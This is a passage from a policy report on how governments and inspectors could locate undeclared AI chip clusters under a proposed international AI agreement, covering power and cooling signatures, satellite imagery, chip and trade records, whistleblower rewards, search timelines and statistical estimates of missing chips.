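The two columns differ mostly because of access. A government can question its own electricians and server dealers, and its police can pose as buyers of smuggled chips. Foreign inspectors can do little of this, so a tip from an insider is worth more to them. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not trial results. The methods aren't rated for finding a single chip, which the drafters don't expect anyone to register.

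### Electricity and heat

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.25 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server's power. Multiplying that by the number of chips in a cluster gives the power draw a searcher might notice.

| H100s | Chips alone | With servers | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 125 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 12.5 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
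| 1,000 | 700 kW | 1.25 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital |
| 100 | 70 kW | 125 kW | Ordinary air conditioners |
| 16 | 11 kW | 20 kW | Nothing unusual |

The descriptions of cooling equipment mostly follow *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which studied the size at which each search method stops working. It puts the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building would stand out.

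The equipment for a cluster of 1,000 H100e looks like that of a hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container, with the kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A data center draws nearly constant power, which is unusual for a large customer, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories do the same. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If each visit took two working days, 30,000 sites would keep about 240 inspectors busy for a year. Even then, the inspectors would have visited only buildings already known as data centers, and millions of ordinary businesses also use around 100 kilowatts.

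Newer chips are harder to find because they do more computing with the same power. About 4,000 B200s provide 10,000 H100e, and the chips alone draw 4 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site built three years from now could hold about four times as much computing power as one built today. The improvement doesn't help someone hiding old chips, because an H100 bought in 2023 will need as much electricity in 2029 as it does now.

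### What satellite images can establish

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that analysts identify large data centers by their pale, flat-roofed halls, rows of backup generators and clusters of big circular fans, all visible in satellite images at 50-centimeter resolution. A similar building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Data centers look different from country to country. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, operators may put electrical substations indoors because of the heat.

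Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all of Malaysia once would cost about $5 million, though the cheapest images may not be detailed enough. Repeated images are more useful than a single set because they can reveal construction. In two case studies in the federation's report, company announcements did not match what the images showed. But the report's methods are for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and it acknowledges that smaller sites may occupy existing buildings in cities.

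Koopmanschap and Barten's lower limit of 10 megawatts relies on one test of image-recognition software by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher. The software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten say more effort or secret intelligence might find smaller sites. The test also used data centers that nobody had tried to hide. They think that if an owner did try, searchers couldn't rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

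If software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of a country's million large buildings, inspectors would have to visit 1,000 sites unnecessarily. Satellite images also can't show whether a data center contains AI chips or a bank's ordinary servers, so somebody still has to go inside. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every site with unusually high power use, including aluminum smelters, to make sure nobody has converted one into a data center.

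### Following chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should mainly track chips. They doubt that anyone could reliably find a site with 5,000 H100s that a state wanted to hide. Such a site would draw only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, but could still join a distributed training run.

A search for buildings would also cover far too much. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI, so inspectors would spend most of their time in places irrelevant to the agreement, including some that handle classified government data. A state may refuse those visits, and an inspector who got in would only want to know about the AI chips. Monitors can instead count chips at the few plants that make them.

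That last advantage applies mainly to new chips. Sales records for old chips often end at a reseller, and after that the only way to find the chips may be to look for the buildings that house them. In "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction. For existing chips, monitoring construction matters more than the paper's title suggests.

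Records of other equipment can connect the two searches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips, and that documents from the suppliers of those components could reveal a hidden site. An investigator could compare deliveries of large chillers and transformers with the list of declared data centers. The same paper recommends combining satellite images and news reports with inspections of suspect sites.

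To find clusters of 100 chips or fewer, investigators have to rely more on purchase and trade records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million in total and were bundled into much larger contracts. Satellites could not have found them. C4ADS also used trade and corporate data to identify 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. At $28,200 per chip, that would buy about 475 H100s, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled to China. This kind of research can identify individual small buyers, but it can't establish how many there are.

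### Rewards for informants

Even a secret data center needs technicians, electricians and suppliers, and any of them could report it. On May 20, 2026, the US Senate passed a bill to pay such whistleblowers, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. It passed by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote.

The bill would create a reward program at BIS, modeled on the one that the Securities and Exchange Commission runs for financial fraud. Sen. Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), lists its main provisions:

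- informants whose original information leads to a fine get 10 to 30 percent of the money collected
- BIS must open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days
- the law keeps informants' identities confidential and protects them from retaliation
- known terrorists and criminals can't collect rewards, and neither can federal employees acting within their duties

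Diverting 1,000 H100s worth $28 million can bring a civil fine of up to $56 million, so an informant could receive a reward of between $5.6 million and $17 million. For 16 H100s, the reward would be at most about $270,000, which may still persuade a technician to come forward.

However, the program would pay informants only when the government collects a fine. If the smuggler is a shell company with no money, or a Chinese firm beyond the reach of US courts, the informant would get nothing. Congress would also provide no new money for the program, so it would depend on fines even though it would have to investigate credible reports from the start.

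A bigger limitation for a register is that the bill covers only illegal exports. An American company that bought its chips lawfully but left them off a domestic register would not have broken export law, so reporting the company would earn no reward. A law creating a register would need its own reward program, perhaps funded by the fine for each undeclared chip.

Rewards probably work best against large sites, because more people know about them. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden cluster has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is:

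*1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of people who know*

If each person who knows about a hidden cluster has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 10 percent with 5 people, 64 percent with 50, and almost certain with 500. The 2 percent is invented, and real insiders don't decide independently. A government could choose staff for their loyalty, and fear of punishment could keep all of them silent. Scher and colleagues expect informants to come forward because states would adopt their agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. Informants seem more likely to come forward in countries where they have a safe way to speak.

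### Estimates of the chance of detection

Researchers disagree about whether a combined search would succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft agreement, concludes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that its combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep an illicit distributed training operation secret. Koopmanschap and Barten, who also favor controlling AI hardware, consider hidden capacity the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the size limit falls. Neither publication gives a tested probability that inspectors would find a particular site.

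The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how many chips a state could hide. In July 2026, it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports that the group thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would find the giant data centers by their size and trace most other chips through the manufacturers' customer records.

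A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, quotes the underlying estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that both governments act competently. The post says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

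Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips under audit, but the quoted estimate is a share of the world's computing power, not China's. China had about a twelfth of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so if it hid 1.4 percent of the world total, it would be hiding about a sixth of its own.

More intrusive searches would narrow the range, but an essay in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. It also argues that limits on what inspectors see leave doubts that domestic opponents can exploit. Better AI tools for analyzing evidence would make both detection and spying easier. Registrars and treaty inspectors therefore need to decide in advance how much uncertainty they can accept.

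### The order of the search

Scher and colleagues would search for the largest clusters first. Their appendix sets four deadlines, counted from the day the agreement takes effect. The last column shows how long the smallest cluster in each group would take to complete a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ operations.

| Deadline | Clusters to bring under monitoring | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
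| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 H100e | 2 years |

Each deadline comes at about the time the smallest cluster in the group could finish such a run, and larger clusters would finish sooner. A site with 9,000 H100e has until day 10 but needs only 1.3 days per run, so it could complete seven prohibited runs before the deadline. A site with 90 H100e could complete five before the end of year 2.

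Governments could meet the first deadline only by preparing before the agreement starts. According to the appendix, they would already be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100e by then, and companies would have installed cameras and other equipment. On day 1, officials would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. By day 10, they would have questioned server makers and construction workers and inspected suspicious sites. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would then move to secure facilities, and international inspectors would accompany the larger shipments.

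The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, but Article V of the agreement sets a limit of 120 days for all clusters above 16 H100e. The appendix expects owners to have reported all their clusters by day 100, so the remaining time is for finding owners who didn't. Two years seems more realistic for that, but a state that met the appendix's timetable could still violate the agreement.

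### Whether most chips are in a few places

This order makes sense if most chips are in large clusters. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which they fitted to Pilz and colleagues' data on AI supercomputers. On that assumption, finding most of the clusters takes much longer than finding most of the chips.

In a Pareto distribution, the number of clusters larger than a given size falls by the same factor each time the size increases tenfold:

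*number of clusters larger than x = constant × x⁻ᵃ*

The exponent *a* determines how quickly clusters become rarer as size increases. With an exponent of 0.8, there are 6.3 times fewer clusters above 10,000 H100e than above 1,000. Because the number of clusters falls by less than the tenfold increase in size, the largest clusters contain most of the computing power. With an exponent of 1.1, there are 12.6 times fewer, and small clusters contain a much larger share of the computing power.

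The table compares these two exponents, chosen for illustration, with cluster sizes running from 16 to 1 million H100e.

| Clusters above | Share of clusters (*a* = 0.8) | Share of H100e (*a* = 0.8) | Share of clusters (*a* = 1.1) | Share of H100e (*a* = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 0.6% | 68% | 0.1% | 29% |
| 1,000 H100e | 3.6% | 84% | 1.1% | 49% |
| 100 H100e | 23% | 95% | 13% | 75% |

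Officials would have two thirds of the computing power under monitoring on day 1 with the lower exponent, but less than a third with the higher one. In the second case, a quarter would still be unmonitored on day 100. A registrar therefore can't plan the search without an estimate of the exponent, even if the distribution is known to be Pareto.

The data behind the fit are incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that as of early 2025 the data covered roughly 20 to 37 percent of Nvidia's H100s, but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Missing small clusters would make the stock of chips look more concentrated than it is. The missing TPUs could have the opposite effect, because Google keeps many TPUs in very large data centers.

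Other evidence, especially the fact that five companies own 71 percent of computing power, suggests that the stock is concentrated. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing *Plan A*, put the share in large, declarable data centers at about 99 percent, but no public inventory confirms a figure that high. By September 2026, Epoch AI had located sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's computing power. Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many data centers below 100 megawatts may go unreported and could add up to a significant amount. A 99-megawatt site could contain nearly 80,000 H100s, so this category includes clusters that a government should find easily.

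### Estimating how many clusters are missing

A registrar can estimate the number of missing clusters by comparing the register with a separate search. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose that owners have declared 900 clusters, and that investigators who haven't seen the list find 200, of which 180 are on it:

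*share declared = 180 ÷ 200 = 90 percent*

*estimated total = 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000 clusters*

About 100 clusters are therefore missing, and the investigators have found 20 of them.

The estimate is too optimistic if the clusters that are easy to find, such as large commercial data centers, are also the ones likely to be declared. A cluster hidden by an intelligence agency is hard to find and unlikely to be declared. The registrar should at least do the calculation separately for each size group. Even then, the estimate would be little help in assessing a state that was deliberately hiding chips, as the incomplete chemical weapons declarations of Libya and Syria suggest.

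Comparing the number of chips made with the number delivered can also reveal missing chips, even if nobody has found the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with public data to estimate an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to named companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million H100e unaccounted for, which they treat as the rough upper limit.

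That limit isn't very safe. The registrar can attribute computing power to a company without finding it, and the company or its government could hide part of a known total. Smuggled chips may also appear under the wrong owner. If estimates from the register and the production balance both put the missing share at about 5 percent, the registrar can have some confidence in the figure. If one estimate is 1 percent and the other is 15, at least one contains a serious error, which the registrar should find before announcing that the register is nearly complete.

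### How the old chips' share shrinks

Even chips that nobody finds become a smaller part of the total as factories produce more. If every new chip enters the register and none of the old ones do, the unregistered share after *t* years is:

*1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)ᵗ*

The top row uses Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2022. The second uses its more recent figure for the year to November 2026. These calculations leave out failures and retirements.

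| Yearly growth in computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.6 times | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A registrar who had found 95 percent of the old stock could multiply these figures by 0.05 to get the missing chips' share of the total. At the fastest rate, that share would be only about 0.1 percent after three years. This assumes that every new chip is registered. If 1 percent of new chips went unregistered each year, the unregistered share would never fall below 1 percent, however thoroughly officials searched for old ones.

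The old chips' share of the total number of chips falls more slowly than their share of computing power, because part of the growth in computing power comes from better chips rather than more of them. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. If that improvement took two years, each year's chips were about 1.6 times as powerful as the last. For total computing power to grow 3.3 times a year, the number of chips would then have to grow only about 2.1 times a year, and the old ones would still be 48 percent of the total after one year, 24 percent after two and 11 percent after three. This matters to a registrar checking serial numbers, because an A100 takes as long to inspect as a B200.

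The absolute amount of hidden compute shrinks only as chips fail. If growth continues at its recent pace, the total stock will be about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026. If 2 percent of it remained hidden, that would be about 1 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Working together at half their peak speed, the hidden chips could reach the lowest limit in 17 minutes and the highest in 12 days. In practice they would probably be scattered over many sites and work more slowly, but a prohibited run might still take only weeks or months.

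Whether the share or the amount of undeclared computing power matters more depends on what people fear. A shrinking share can reassure someone who worries about a rival gaining the lead. Scher and Thiergart note that whoever has the most computing power may continue to have the most capable AI, since everyone benefits from better algorithms. *Plan A* depends on this reasoning. Alexander reports that the group calculated China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid 1.5 percent of its own computing power.

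Someone worried about a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a biological weapon, should care about how much a hidden cluster can do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cluster can do 27 times as much after three years as it could at the start. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year, the rest could still do about 23 times as much. Even under the draft agreement's limits on AI research, the hidden chips would become more useful whenever better methods leaked out.

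If the total number of chips grows more slowly, more of the old stock will have to be found by searching. If the total grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, old chips would still make up 30 percent of it after three years, and owners would probably keep them longer because replacements would be scarcer. An agreement that limited chip production would have the same effect. If production stopped, a register that missed 5 percent of chips at the start would still be missing 5 percent ten years later, apart from chips that had broken down.
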